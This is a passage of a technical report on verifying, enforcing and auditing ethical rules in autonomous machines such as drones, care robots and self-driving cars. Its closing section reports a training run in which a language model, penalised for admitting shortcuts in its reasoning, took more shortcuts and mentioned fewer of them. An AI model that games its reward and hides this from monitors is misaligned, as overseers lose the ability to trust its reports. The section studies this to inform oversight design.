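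|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the decision program | Given what the program takes to be true, it always picks the option its rules rank best | A decision program written as explicit rules, separate from the other software | The machine may have to choose between bad options under a short list of principles |
| Conformance of a design model | No run of the modelled design breaks a rule or misses a deadline | A precise model of how the machine behaves over time | The design can still change, and time limits matter |
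| Runtime enforcement | Nothing in advance about the machine's own choices, but the enforcer blocks or replaces those that break a rule | Access to the machine's readings and commands | The machine learned its behaviour, or the rules will change after sale |

### An aircraft with failed brakes

The best-known proof about ethical choices concerns an uncrewed aircraft and appears in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). The paper covers vehicles in which a separate program, called a rational agent, makes the high-level decisions. The agent stores its information as "beliefs", explicit statements such as "the brakes have failed". Programmers write the rules that lead from beliefs and goals to plans, so a model checker can go through the possible beliefs and determine what the agent does in each case.

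The aircraft normally follows the rules of the air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan is not working, the agent requests new ones from a route planner, which labels each plan with the principles it might break. The agent then compares the plans using an ethical policy, a list of principles ranked by how serious it is to break them. Dennis, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a later set of slides, puts the comparison roughly as follows:

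1. A plan that breaks no principle is better than one that does.
2. If both plans break principles, ignore those they have in common and compare the most serious one left on each side. The plan with the less serious breach is better.
3. If those are equally serious, the plan with fewer breaches is better.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, applies this policy to a case where the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The ranks run from 1, the least serious, to 4.

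| Route | Principles at risk, with rank | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | 3 |
| Continue straight on | Crewed aircraft (4) | 4 |

The agent turns left. In a second example, the aircraft runs low on fuel, and the agent needs the tie-break to choose where to land. Landing on an empty public road risks damaging infrastructure (4) and breaks a low-flying rule (2). Landing in a field with power lines carries the same two labels, but also risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and damaging the aircraft (1). The agent ignores the labels that both options share, which leaves none for the road, so it chooses the road.

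The policy does not account for probability. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person gets the same label as a plan that is almost certain to hit one. The agent would therefore wreck the aircraft to avoid a negligible risk to someone on the ground. A policy for real use would need risk thresholds or estimates, and the proof would then depend on those too.

### What the proof establishes

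The 2016 abstract reports a proof that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". In the earlier paper's example of such a proof, another aircraft approaches head on, and the right turn required by the rules of the air fails to avoid it. The agent can then turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. The model checker explored every order in which these plans might be tried and fail. It covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each of four properties. Together, these properties require that if the chosen plan breaks a principle, every untried plan breaks one at least as serious.

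The four properties do not guarantee that the agent chooses "the most ethical plan". If the left turn has failed, returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4). The emergency landing carries that risk too, and also breaks the low-flying rule (rank 2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (rank 3). An agent that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also breaks a principle of rank 4. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always takes the best option. An auditor needs to read the formulas, since a summary may describe a stronger guarantee than they provide.

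The printed program for the brake failure reverses the ranks given in the text, with 4 for damage to the aircraft's own body and 1 for hitting the crewed aircraft. The program for the head-on encounter keeps the text's order. If software interpreted the brake-failure ranks the same way as the head-on ones, the agent would continue straight into the crewed aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed.

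### Robots that predict consequences

In the aircraft examples, the researchers wrote the planner's labels by hand, but a robot in a changing environment has to work out the consequences of its actions itself. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a "consequence engine" that simulates each available action and scores the outcome for everyone involved (0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole). If every action leaves the human equally safe, the robot follows its normal preferences. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the human, even if that means colliding with them.

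The researchers tested the engine on small wheeled robots, with other robots playing the humans. The rescuer always diverted a single "human" from the hole. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine so that a model checker could examine it. Their version first keeps only the actions that are best for humans, then chooses among those by what is best for the robot. It runs in the five-by-five grid from the start of this report, which has a hole in the middle. They proved that the robot always reached its target, but could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger.

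The verification did prove a narrower property for each of the two people: if the robot believes the person is in danger and has a safe path to them, the person never falls into the hole. This is surprising, because the robot cannot always rescue two people at once. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. From there, whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked its path to the second person. The safe-path condition was then false, so the property held whether or not that person fell in. A robot that chose at random among equally good squares might have had to abandon someone it could have reached. An auditor should ask how often the "if" part of a proved property is true.

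Bremner, Dennis and colleagues moved from the grid to physical robots in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. A separate ethical layer simulates the robot's options and can also propose its own plans, such as intercepting someone heading towards danger. This allows it to start a rescue, which it could not do if it could only veto the robot's plans. The researchers used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as the ethical code for their tests because the laws are simple and well known, but did not recommend them for real machines.

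*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes how that team verified the layer's decision module. The team gave the module two or three candidate tasks and had the model checker vary which task each law favoured. They proved, for example, that if the chosen task broke the third law, which tells a robot to protect itself, every alternative broke the first or second. The model checker used the same code that ran on the robot, so nobody had to rewrite the rules for the proof and risk changing them.

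According to Dennis, later projects used separate modules for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, with an arbiter to decide between them. They also applied defeasible logic to simplify the rules and developed ways to reason about uncertain outcomes. The recent SLEEC work uses specific triggers and exceptions instead of a few broad principles. The older proofs are still a good model for machines that may have to choose between bad options.

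### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher use an example from their own work to argue that developers need to do more than ask the people affected for their values, write those values down and get approval.

A smart home can turn on the lights and try to evacuate the people inside. It follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The developers gave "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity. Few people would object to either number. If there is a fire at night, turning on the lights and evacuating people has a total value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the good outweighs the bad.

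But double effect also forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. In this model, people can leave only if they can see, and at night they can see only if the lights are on. Having the lights on therefore counts as a bad means to a good end, so the program ruled out the evacuation.

The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now favour treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights, so that it is no longer a means to anything. This would not be enough in the simplified model they print, because double effect also requires at least one intended consequence to be good. The model lists only "people leave the house" and "lights are on" as intended, and neither has a positive value because the 10 is assigned to "people are safe". Someone who approved the values in good faith would be unlikely to notice this.

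Dennis and Fisher propose proving two kinds of property:

- **The program applies its ethical theory correctly.** This usually means that it always chooses the option the theory considers least bad. The smart home would have passed, since it applied double effect exactly.
- **The theory and rules give the right answer in chosen scenarios.** For example, the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. The smart home would have failed.

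The scenarios can be general. In one check, the aircraft had up to four places to land: an empty field, a public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The model checker tried every combination of available places and confirmed that the aircraft used the road only if no empty field was available. This kind of check would also expose the reversed ranks in the brake-failure program.

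The second kind is closer to validation, because somebody has to decide what the right answer is. People can agree on this more easily for particular scenarios than for a whole theory. For example, people who disagree about double effect can still agree that a burning house should be evacuated. Dennis and Fisher do not claim to have a complete list of properties. They suggest that a system that learns its users' values could rerun standard scenarios after each change.

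### A call that comes one minute too late

The proofs so far are about which option a program chooses. Many of the SLEEC rules in this report also have deadlines, so developers have to check how the whole design behaves over time. They can model the design in RoboChart, a robotics diagram language with an exact mathematical meaning. Software then checks every run of the model against the rules.

Ordinary methods of comparing a model with a specification do not suit SLEEC rules well, because they cannot separate what a robot does from the information it needs. For example, a robot following a rule that applies above a certain temperature does not need its own thermometer if it can get the reading elsewhere. Calinescu and colleagues describe a method that allows for this.

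It produced the counterexample in which ALMI, the care robot, is slow to abandon an errand after a fall and misses its four-minute limit for calling help. The full sequence is below, with each tick of the model's clock standing for one minute:

| Event | Minutes since the fall |
|---|---|
| It is mealtime, the user is free, and the robot announces the meal | Before the fall |
| The robot starts to fetch ingredients | Before the fall |
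| The user falls | 0 |
| The robot abandons the errand | 3 |
| The user assents, and the robot calls for help | 5 |

The engineers can see from this which steps took up the time. If the last two minutes cannot be shortened, the robot has to abandon its errand within two minutes. It could also ask for assent while it is still putting down the ingredients, instead of waiting until the fifth minute as it does in this design. After any repair, the engineers have to run the check again, because another task may cause a similar delay.

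Counting in whole minutes can hide a breach near the limit. Suppose the limit is four minutes, the model's clock ticks on the minute, the user falls at 10:00:05 and the robot calls at 10:04:55. The run would pass because only four ticks occur between the fall and the call, although they are 4 minutes and 50 seconds apart. One-second ticks would reduce the error to less than a second, but a five-minute run would contain 300 ticks instead of five, and the search could become much larger. Keeping the one-minute ticks and setting a stricter limit in the model solves the problem with less computation.

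Once a design has passed, existing tools can translate the RoboChart model into code for a simulation or the robot itself, which preserves the link between the proof and the machine. But if engineers later edit the code by hand, the proof no longer covers what they changed.

### From Arkin's governor to enforcement by rules

Neither kind of proof works well for a machine that learned its behaviour from data, because it may have no explicit rules for a model checker to examine. The alternative is to check each action before the machine takes it. An early example is the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for military uncrewed aircraft. It checked each plan against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocked any that failed.

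A governor that can only block plans works poorly when every plan is bad. In the brake-failure example, all three routes break a principle. If the governor blocked them all, the aircraft would keep rolling straight ahead, which is the worst route. Dennis and colleagues therefore let their agent break a principle when it has no better option.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, describe an enforcer that can order actions as well as prevent them. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. The enforcer works in three steps:

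1. A monitor turns the robot's readings into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the user did fewer repetitions than expected".
2. The enforcer passes the conditions to a formal model of the rules, which runs alongside the robot in a set of tools called ASMETA. The model returns the actions that the rules require.
3. An executor turns these actions into tasks, which override anything else the robot had planned.

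The rules are separate from the robot's software, so the centre can replace them while the robot is in use. The software can plan the robot's actions by any method, including machine learning.

The researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions for their nine rules, and the enforcer ordered the expected action every time. By the rule of three, that gives 95 per cent confidence that it would be wrong in fewer than 0.4 per cent of similar cases. The result shows that the enforcer computes what the formal rules require. But the researchers fed in the conditions directly and simulated the robot's senses and movements, so they did not test whether a robot would notice when a patient is tired.

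The enforcer took 76 milliseconds on average to respond, and 104 at most. This hardly matters for a robot that waits a minute between exercises, but a car at 30 m/s would travel 2.3 metres in 76 milliseconds. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It was about 300 milliseconds for 300 clauses, so 600 clauses would take more than a second if the trend continued. The rule sets published so far are much smaller.

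The researchers also tried one rule on a real humanoid robot, which showed a patient the next exercise and asked how to proceed. This prototype could not yet handle time limits, so it could not enforce the one-minute rest the rule requires.

### When two tools read "unless" differently

The enforcer also handles exceptions differently from the SLEEC language described earlier. In SLEEC, the last exception whose condition holds decides what the machine must do. In the formal model published by De Sanctis and colleagues, an exception applies only if the conditions of all earlier exceptions also hold.

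If a patient is not ready to eat at mealtime, the robot must give a reminder. The rule has three exceptions, in this order: patients who are asleep, patients in REM sleep, and patients at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar).

| Patient at risk of hypoglycaemia who is not ready to eat | What the enforcer orders | If the last true exception decides |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | Remind the patient to eat | Alert the nurse |
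| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Wake the patient gently, and alert the nurse if this fails within five minutes | Alert the nurse |
| In REM sleep | Alert the nurse | Alert the nurse |

The 750 tests could not reveal this problem, because their expected answers were evidently based on the same reading of the rule. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that the order in a similar rule about exercise is deliberate. The robot should encourage a patient before it asks about physical problems, and its main software should handle severe problems. They give no such reason for the mealtime rule. The four experts who reviewed the rules all came from fields related to computer science. A nurse might have questioned giving only a reminder to a patient with low blood sugar.

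Anyone who transfers a rule set from one tool to another should run the same scenarios in both, because two programs can each meet their own specification and still differ in, for example, when they call a nurse.

### Checking a language model that drives

SANDRA, the system in which a language model proposes driving actions, enforces its rules more strictly. The model ranks three combinations of speed and lane, such as "decelerate and stay in lane". For each one, a checker calculates all the positions and speeds the car could reach over the next few seconds, and removes those that would cause a collision or break a formalised traffic rule. If none remain at some point in that period, the proposal fails. The car follows the highest-ranked proposal that passes, or makes an emergency stop if none does.

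In one test, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. The language model, GPT-4o, first proposed accelerating into the right-hand lane. The checker rejected this because after 2.4 seconds every position the car could reach overlapped with the vehicle ahead. It also rejected the second proposal, to keep the same speed and change lanes, but accepted the third, to slow down and stay in lane. When Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, the third proposal failed too. The car was already so close to the vehicle ahead that it could not restore a safe distance without breaking the rule against unnecessary braking, so it made an emergency stop.

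They then compared versions of SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving program based on a language model, in simulated motorway traffic. Each program drove 30 times in each of three settings, for up to 30 time steps. The ranges in the table cover the three settings.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Steps with emergency braking | Average steps with no collision or rule breach |
|---|---|---|---|
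| DiLu | 53–93% | Not applicable | 8–12 |
| SANDRA, likeliest movements of other vehicles | 73–83% | 7% | 11–15 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% | About 20 |
| SANDRA, all movements it considers possible | 100% | 4–8% | 13–17 |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% | 20–21 |

The checker prevented collisions in every run when it allowed for all the movements it classed as possible, but the best version obeyed all three traffic rules in only about two-thirds of the steps. Adding the rules also made the car brake hard about a quarter of the time, and in the lightest traffic it covered 25 per cent less distance. Lin and colleagues explain that many runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, which accounts for much of the braking. These runs also show that the checker cannot always undo an existing breach.

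The check took 0.033 seconds on average, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to make its proposals, long enough for the car to travel 43 metres at 7.7 m/s. A smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds. The checker could have examined all 12 possible combinations before either model answered, so the model is mainly useful for choosing which safe action to take. Newer models may choose better, but the guarantee against collisions does not depend on which model is used.

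### What can go wrong after a successful proof

The proof shows only that the agent chooses the least unethical plan "to the best of its beliefs", which is a serious limitation because those beliefs can be wrong. Suppose the camera on the aircraft with failed brakes does not detect the airport worker. The right turn then carries only one label, for damage to the aircraft (1), while the left turn still carries two. The agent turns right and hits the worker. The proof still holds, because the agent chose the least unethical plan according to its beliefs.

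Wrong predictions have a similar effect. In the densest traffic, SANDRA still collided in one of 30 runs when it applied the traffic rules but considered only the most likely movements of other vehicles. The version that considers all possible movements also relies on assumptions, such as how fast other vehicles can accelerate and which traffic rules they follow. A driver who suddenly crosses into oncoming traffic may violate those assumptions.

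A model can also differ from the machine. In the grid version of the rescue experiment, the robot could move to any square in one step. A physical robot needs time to get there, and its wheels may slip. ALMI's design model could assume that the robot abandons an errand in two minutes, when a robot with a full tray and a low battery needs four. Developers can measure such times on the real machine and use the longest one in the model, plus a margin. They have to repeat the measurements whenever the motor, battery or software changes.

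Some models are too large to search. The aircraft proof needed only 54 states, and Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale. If a policy has ten principles, each plan has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of breaches, so five available plans have 1,024⁵, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. At a million combinations a second, checking them all would take a computer about 36 years. The order of the plans makes no difference, so the computer could skip combinations that differ only in order and finish in about four months. Such simplifications often make a proof possible, but each adds an assumption that somebody has to justify.

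Finally, a rule may depend on a condition that no sensor can detect reliably. One rule for the rehabilitation robot lets a patient have a different meal if they are "particularly distressed". Another depends on whether a patient "cares about privacy". In the tests, the researchers set these conditions to true or false. A real robot would have to infer them from the patient's voice, face or answers, and may get them wrong more often for some patients than for others.

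Timing adds to the difficulty because, as Calinescu and colleagues point out, a person's consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot updates its readings several times a second. The developer has to decide how long consent remains valid. If the robot asks too rarely, it may rely on consent that the user has withdrawn, and if it asks too often, the user may start agreeing just to stop the questions.

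### Partial proof as evidence

The researchers who develop these methods say they never intended the proof to stand alone, although critics could conclude that its many conditions make it of little use to a regulator. Bremner and colleagues accept that nobody can show that a machine in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they argue that a developer can show that it acts "for the right reasons". Dennis and colleagues apply the proof to the decision program because it is the new part of the system. They say certification authorities already know how to assess the lower-level software that flies an aircraft, since conventional aircraft have it too.

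This reply is convincing if the developer states what the proof assumes and tests those assumptions separately. Suppose a proof shows that ALMI calls for help in time after every fall it detects, unless the user refuses. The proof cannot show how many falls the robot will detect. If it detects 970 out of 1,000 staged falls, the proof and the test together suggest that about 97 per cent of similar falls would lead to a timely call. Without the proof, the developer would also have to test each fall alongside everything else the robot might be doing, such as fetching ingredients, recharging or answering the door.

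The combined figure is reliable only if the staged falls cover the conditions in which people fall, including dark bedrooms. If the robot detects just 80 per cent of falls in a dark bedroom, one in five people who fall there will get no call, even though the proof is correct.

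## Auditing the behaviour of a system in use

Staged falls can only approximate what happens in people's homes. Once a machine is in use, its logs can show how it behaves there, and an auditor can compare them with the same rules that the developer used for the proof. An audit has five steps:

1. Fix the version of the specification that applied at the time.
2. Decide what the machine has to log.
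3. Run a monitor over the log. A runtime monitor is a program that compares a system's behaviour with a specification, either live or from a recording.
4. Sort the breaches into justified, excusable and faulty ones.
5. Trace the causes of the faulty ones.

The second step has to happen before the machine goes on sale, because nobody can recover data that it never recorded.

### Fixing the rules and planning the log

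The same log can pass under one version of a rule and fail under another. Suppose a user falls and refuses help, and ALMI, the care robot, calls for help two minutes later. That breaks R3, which forbids a call for four minutes after a refusal, but not the repaired rule R3', which forbids it for only one. The auditor therefore needs to know the rules as they stood that day, any settings the user had changed, and which program interpreted the rules, since two programs can treat "unless" differently. It is best to settle all this before anyone opens the log, so that nobody can choose a time limit to suit the results.

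The rules determine what the log must contain. For R3', the log must record the time of the fall, whether the user responded, whether the user assented, and the time of any call. If the log leaves out a reading that an exception depends on, the auditor cannot tell an excused breach from an unexcused one.

Even a complete log can miss the worst failures. If ALMI does not detect a fall, the log contains no trigger, and a monitor will report that the robot obeyed every rule. An auditor also needs evidence from outside the robot, such as ambulance records, complaints, or a second sensor in a sample of homes.

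### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield, whose team built the consequence engine, and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed the ethical black box, a robot equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. The box, which can be a device or software, securely records the robot's sensor readings, its movements and its control program's decisions, so that investigators can examine near misses as well as accidents.

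Charisi and colleagues argued that the box must also record the internal state of whatever makes the ethical decisions. For example, if the aircraft with failed brakes turns right and hits the airport worker, a record of its movements would look the same in all three cases below.

| What the agent's recorded state shows | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| It had no belief that a worker was there | Camera or recognition software |
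| It knew about the worker, but the right turn had no label for danger to people | Route planner |
| The right turn had the correct label, and the agent still preferred it | Ranking of principles, or the program that applies it |

A recorder is useful only if investigators know what to do with its data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) sets out a draft framework that aims for the rigour of air and rail investigations. The researchers have since tried out the process in a series of mock accidents. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident to a person wearing a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the black box data to work out what had happened, why,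 and how to prevent it. Mock accidents are a good way to test the process because the organisers know what happened and can see what the investigators miss. They are less useful for showing how a manufacturer facing a lawsuit would behave.

Privacy is still an open problem. A recorder in a care robot may capture people undressing, talking to a doctor or refusing help, and visitors who never agreed to be recorded. The robot could store only conclusions, such as "user did not respond", and delete the audio, but if the software mistook a groan for a reply, an investigator could not find out. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite raw recordings after a few hours unless a fall, complaint or emergency call triggers the robot to keep them.

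Manufacturers may also object that detailed records of decisions reveal trade secrets. The regulator could inspect the records in confidence and publish only the findings, though an injured person's lawyer may reasonably want more than the findings. A law requiring manufacturers to record data would still have to specify who may read it.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, makes transparency a checkable requirement. It has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5, and an assessor can test whether a system reaches a given level.

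The scales differ because the groups need different information. A certifier mainly needs to know how the developer designed and tested the system, while an investigator needs a record of what the system did and, at the upper levels, what it decided and why. The standard does not prescribe a level for any particular product. A regulator might require a high level for investigators of care robot accidents and a lower one for the general public, who rarely encounter these robots.

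The score does not measure how well the machine behaves. A car could reach level 5 on every scale and still drive through red lights, although investigators would be able to find out why.

### Monitoring traffic law on Chinese roads

*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2024) reports one of the most detailed trials of a monitor. It expresses six articles of Chinese traffic law in temporal logic, each as a trigger and a test. For instance, the monitor checks following distance only when a vehicle is on the main carriageway with another vehicle ahead. The triggers avoid the problem with the German stop-sign figure, which counted vehicles that never reached a stop sign.

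The researchers ran the monitor over drone recordings of human drivers, about five hours from four highways and 16 hours from four junctions.

| Rule | Cases checked | Breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84.5% |
| Do not impede others when changing lanes | 3,729 | 19.3% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.9% |
| Do not drive along a lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
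| Give way when turning left | 5,467 | 1.8% |

Yu and colleagues explain that the first two figures result mainly from congestion. Where a highway has two lanes in one direction, Chinese law sets a minimum speed of 100 km/h in the left lane, unless a sign shows a different limit. It also requires a gap of at least 50 metres, even at lower speeds. One vehicle in slow traffic broke both rules by driving at 55.5 km/h, 19.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles were travelling at the same speed, the German safe-distance formula would have required only 18.4 metres, given a one-second reaction time and the braking figures from the earlier example. The monitor applied the law as written, but a list of 15,000 drivers who were too close in a traffic jam would be of little use to an inspector.

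The law does not define "impede", so the researchers looked for signs of it in the recordings. They counted a driver as impeded if, for example, the driver had to brake harder than 0.7 m/s² for a vehicle that moved in ahead. From this they derived a minimum gap that depends on the difference in speed. A vehicle that moves in while travelling 5 m/s slower than the one behind needs a gap of about 31 metres.

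This threshold wrongly flagged 160 lane changes and missed 8 that it should have flagged. The researchers give a false-positive rate of 24 per cent, which implies that about 670 of the 767 lane changes were acceptable and about 100 were not. The threshold therefore produced about 250 flags, nearly two-thirds of them wrong. The threshold for left turns produced more misses than false alarms, with 42 misses and 9 false alarms in 341 cases. It would be the better model for automatic fines, since the lane-change threshold is acceptable only if a person reviews each flag.

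The researchers also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three breaches on a test road. In one, the vehicle caught up with slower traffic ahead. The monitor flagged a breach at 23.3 seconds, when the gap fell to 50 metres, and cleared it at 32.5 seconds, when the vehicle changed lanes. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds.

The monitor is therefore fast enough to warn the driving software as well as inform a regulator. But it gets its information from the vehicle's system, so it misses whatever the vehicle fails to detect.

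### A breach that an exception excuses

The invented log below uses the German safe-distance formula with the same braking figures and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. The exception that allows three seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in also applies. At 10:00:01, a van cuts in ahead at 30 m/s and stays at that speed.

| Time | Car's speed | Gap | Required gap | Rule status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
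| 10:00:00 | 30 m/s | 40 m | 20 m | Kept |
| 10:00:01 | 30 m/s | 12 m | 20 m | Breach flagged; cut-in recorded, exception starts |
| 10:00:02 | 29 m/s | 12.5 m | 16 m | Breach excused, two seconds left |
| 10:00:03 | 28 m/s | 14 m | 12 m | Kept |

The car brakes gently, which widens the gap and shortens the distance it needs, so it complies again after about 1.7 seconds. If it had stayed at 30 m/s, the gap would have remained 12 metres, and the excuse would have run out at 10:00:04.

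The verdict depends on the entry that records the cut-in. If the car had driven too close to a van that was there all along, briefly stopped detecting it and then detected it again, the software might have recorded a cut-in that never happened. An auditor should compare a sample of excused breaches with the raw camera images, because errors of this kind always favour the manufacturer.

### Sorting breaches and tracing their causes

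Lawyers distinguish between justifying an act and excusing it. The distinction is useful here because the two need different evidence. A breach is justified if the machine broke the rule deliberately for a reason the specification allows, such as crossing a solid line to let an ambulance pass. It is excusable if the machine could not have prevented the breach and it responded properly, as with the van. Any other breach is faulty.

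To accept a justification, the auditor has to confirm that there was an ambulance, that the software had detected it, and that the car had no lawful way to make room. To confirm the last point, the auditor has to rerun the planner and see which other paths were available. If the specification ranks its rules, breaking a lower one is justified only when every available path would have broken that rule or a higher one.

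Auditors need to check excuses, such as another driver cutting in, across the whole fleet, because they cannot judge how a car drives from one cut-in. If a fleet records ten times as many cut-ins as human drivers on the same roads, its cars may be leaving gaps where other drivers do not expect them, and the manufacturer can change that.

A large fleet may produce more flags than anybody can review. Manas and colleagues point out that some temporal logics measure how far a rule is from being satisfied. The car in the log was about 8 metres short at 10:00:01 and about 4 metres short a second later. The auditor can therefore start with the largest shortfalls, and should also review a random sample of unflagged journeys. If a sample of 300 contains no breach, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses a breach in fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged journeys.

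To trace a fault, the auditor can rerun the software and correct one thing at a time. Suppose a car passed too close to a cyclist. The auditor replaces the cyclist's detected position with the true one and reruns the software. If the car now keeps its distance, the fault lies in the sensors or the recognition software. If it still passes too close, the fault lies in the planning or control software, or in the rule itself.

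### Harm and responsibility

A car may break a rule without hurting anyone, or injure someone while obeying every rule, so an investigator also has to ask whether the machine harmed anybody. This question is harder to answer than it seems. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a formal definition of harm for this purpose in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. They note that the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

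In their main example, a self-driving car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and will hit it within eight seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver ten seconds to take over, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence instead, and Bob is injured. Hitting the stationary vehicle would have injured him much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have steered around the vehicle and escaped unhurt.

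The definition gives each outcome a value: 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury at the fence, and 0 for the worse collision. It also needs a default, which is roughly what Bob could reasonably expect, here 1. The car's action harmed Bob if it meets the first two conditions below, and strictly harmed him if it meets all three:

1. Bob's outcome was worse than the default.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
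3. The alternative would have left Bob at least as well off.

Bob's outcome of 0.5 is below 1, so the first condition holds. The second is less obvious, because doing nothing would have led to the worse collision. But the definition lets the investigator change the action while holding some actual facts fixed, in this case that Bob's car never hit the stationary vehicle. With that fixed, Bob is unhurt if the car does not steer into the fence, so steering into the fence caused his injury.

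This is needed for cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The heart attack killed him, although the cannonball would otherwise have done so.

The manufacturer and Bob disagree about the third condition, because they have different alternatives in mind:

| Whose account | Alternative to the fence | Bob's outcome | Strict harm? |
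|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Do nothing | 0 | No |
| Bob | Alert Bob | 1, if he is right about his driving | Yes |

The definition narrows the dispute to whether the car should have been able to alert Bob and what he would have done if it had. Researchers could study the second question by giving drivers eight seconds' warning in a simulator. Assuming every driver who failed to avoid the vehicle would suffer the worse injuries, an alert would be better than the fence on average if more than half of drivers escaped unhurt. The first question is about the design. If the manufacturer gave the car only two options, the software did not malfunction, and whoever wrote or approved the ten-second standard is responsible for leaving out the alert.

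Bob's manoeuvre would also have taken him into oncoming traffic, so the investigator has to repeat the analysis for the other drivers. Beckers and colleagues argue that it is not always appropriate to multiply each person's possible harm by its probability and add up the results, and they develop alternatives in a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the definition counts too many actions as harmful, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. In the fence example, the definition counts the car's action as harm even though, on the manufacturer's account, the car took the better of its two options. They prefer to compare what the machine did with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines.

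The objection is convincing against the first two conditions alone, but much weaker against strict harm. Richens and colleagues accept that strict harm is essentially the same as their own definition, except that it considers every possible default action and adds a cut-off. The default action also creates a problem for regulators, because if it is whatever the specification requires, a car that follows its specification never counts as harming anyone, however bad the specification is. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a rare allergy. An investigator should therefore use strict harm to assign responsibility, and treat harm that is not strict as a reason to ask whether the machine should have had better options.

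The choice of default can decide a case. If an owner falls and a robot vacuum cleaner does not call for help, few people would say that it harmed the owner, because nobody expects it to call. If ALMI does not call, its user has lost something that the specification required it to provide. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults and regard this flexibility as an advantage, but it could easily become a disadvantage in court. Regulators should therefore set the defaults for common accidents in advance.

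### Why a machine's stated reasons are weak evidence

The aircraft's recorded beliefs are good evidence because the program chooses its plan from them. Many learned systems can now explain their actions in words, and reading these explanations would save an auditor a lot of work, but a language model's written reasoning is weaker evidence. Although it may influence what the model does next, the model also learned to produce it, and training can change the reasoning without improving the behaviour.

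Google observed this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run accidentally penalised the model for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) that showed up in its written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage.

| Measure | Change during training |
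|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An auditor who searched the reasoning for admissions would have concluded that the model was improving when its solutions were getting worse. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write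 in their reasoning.

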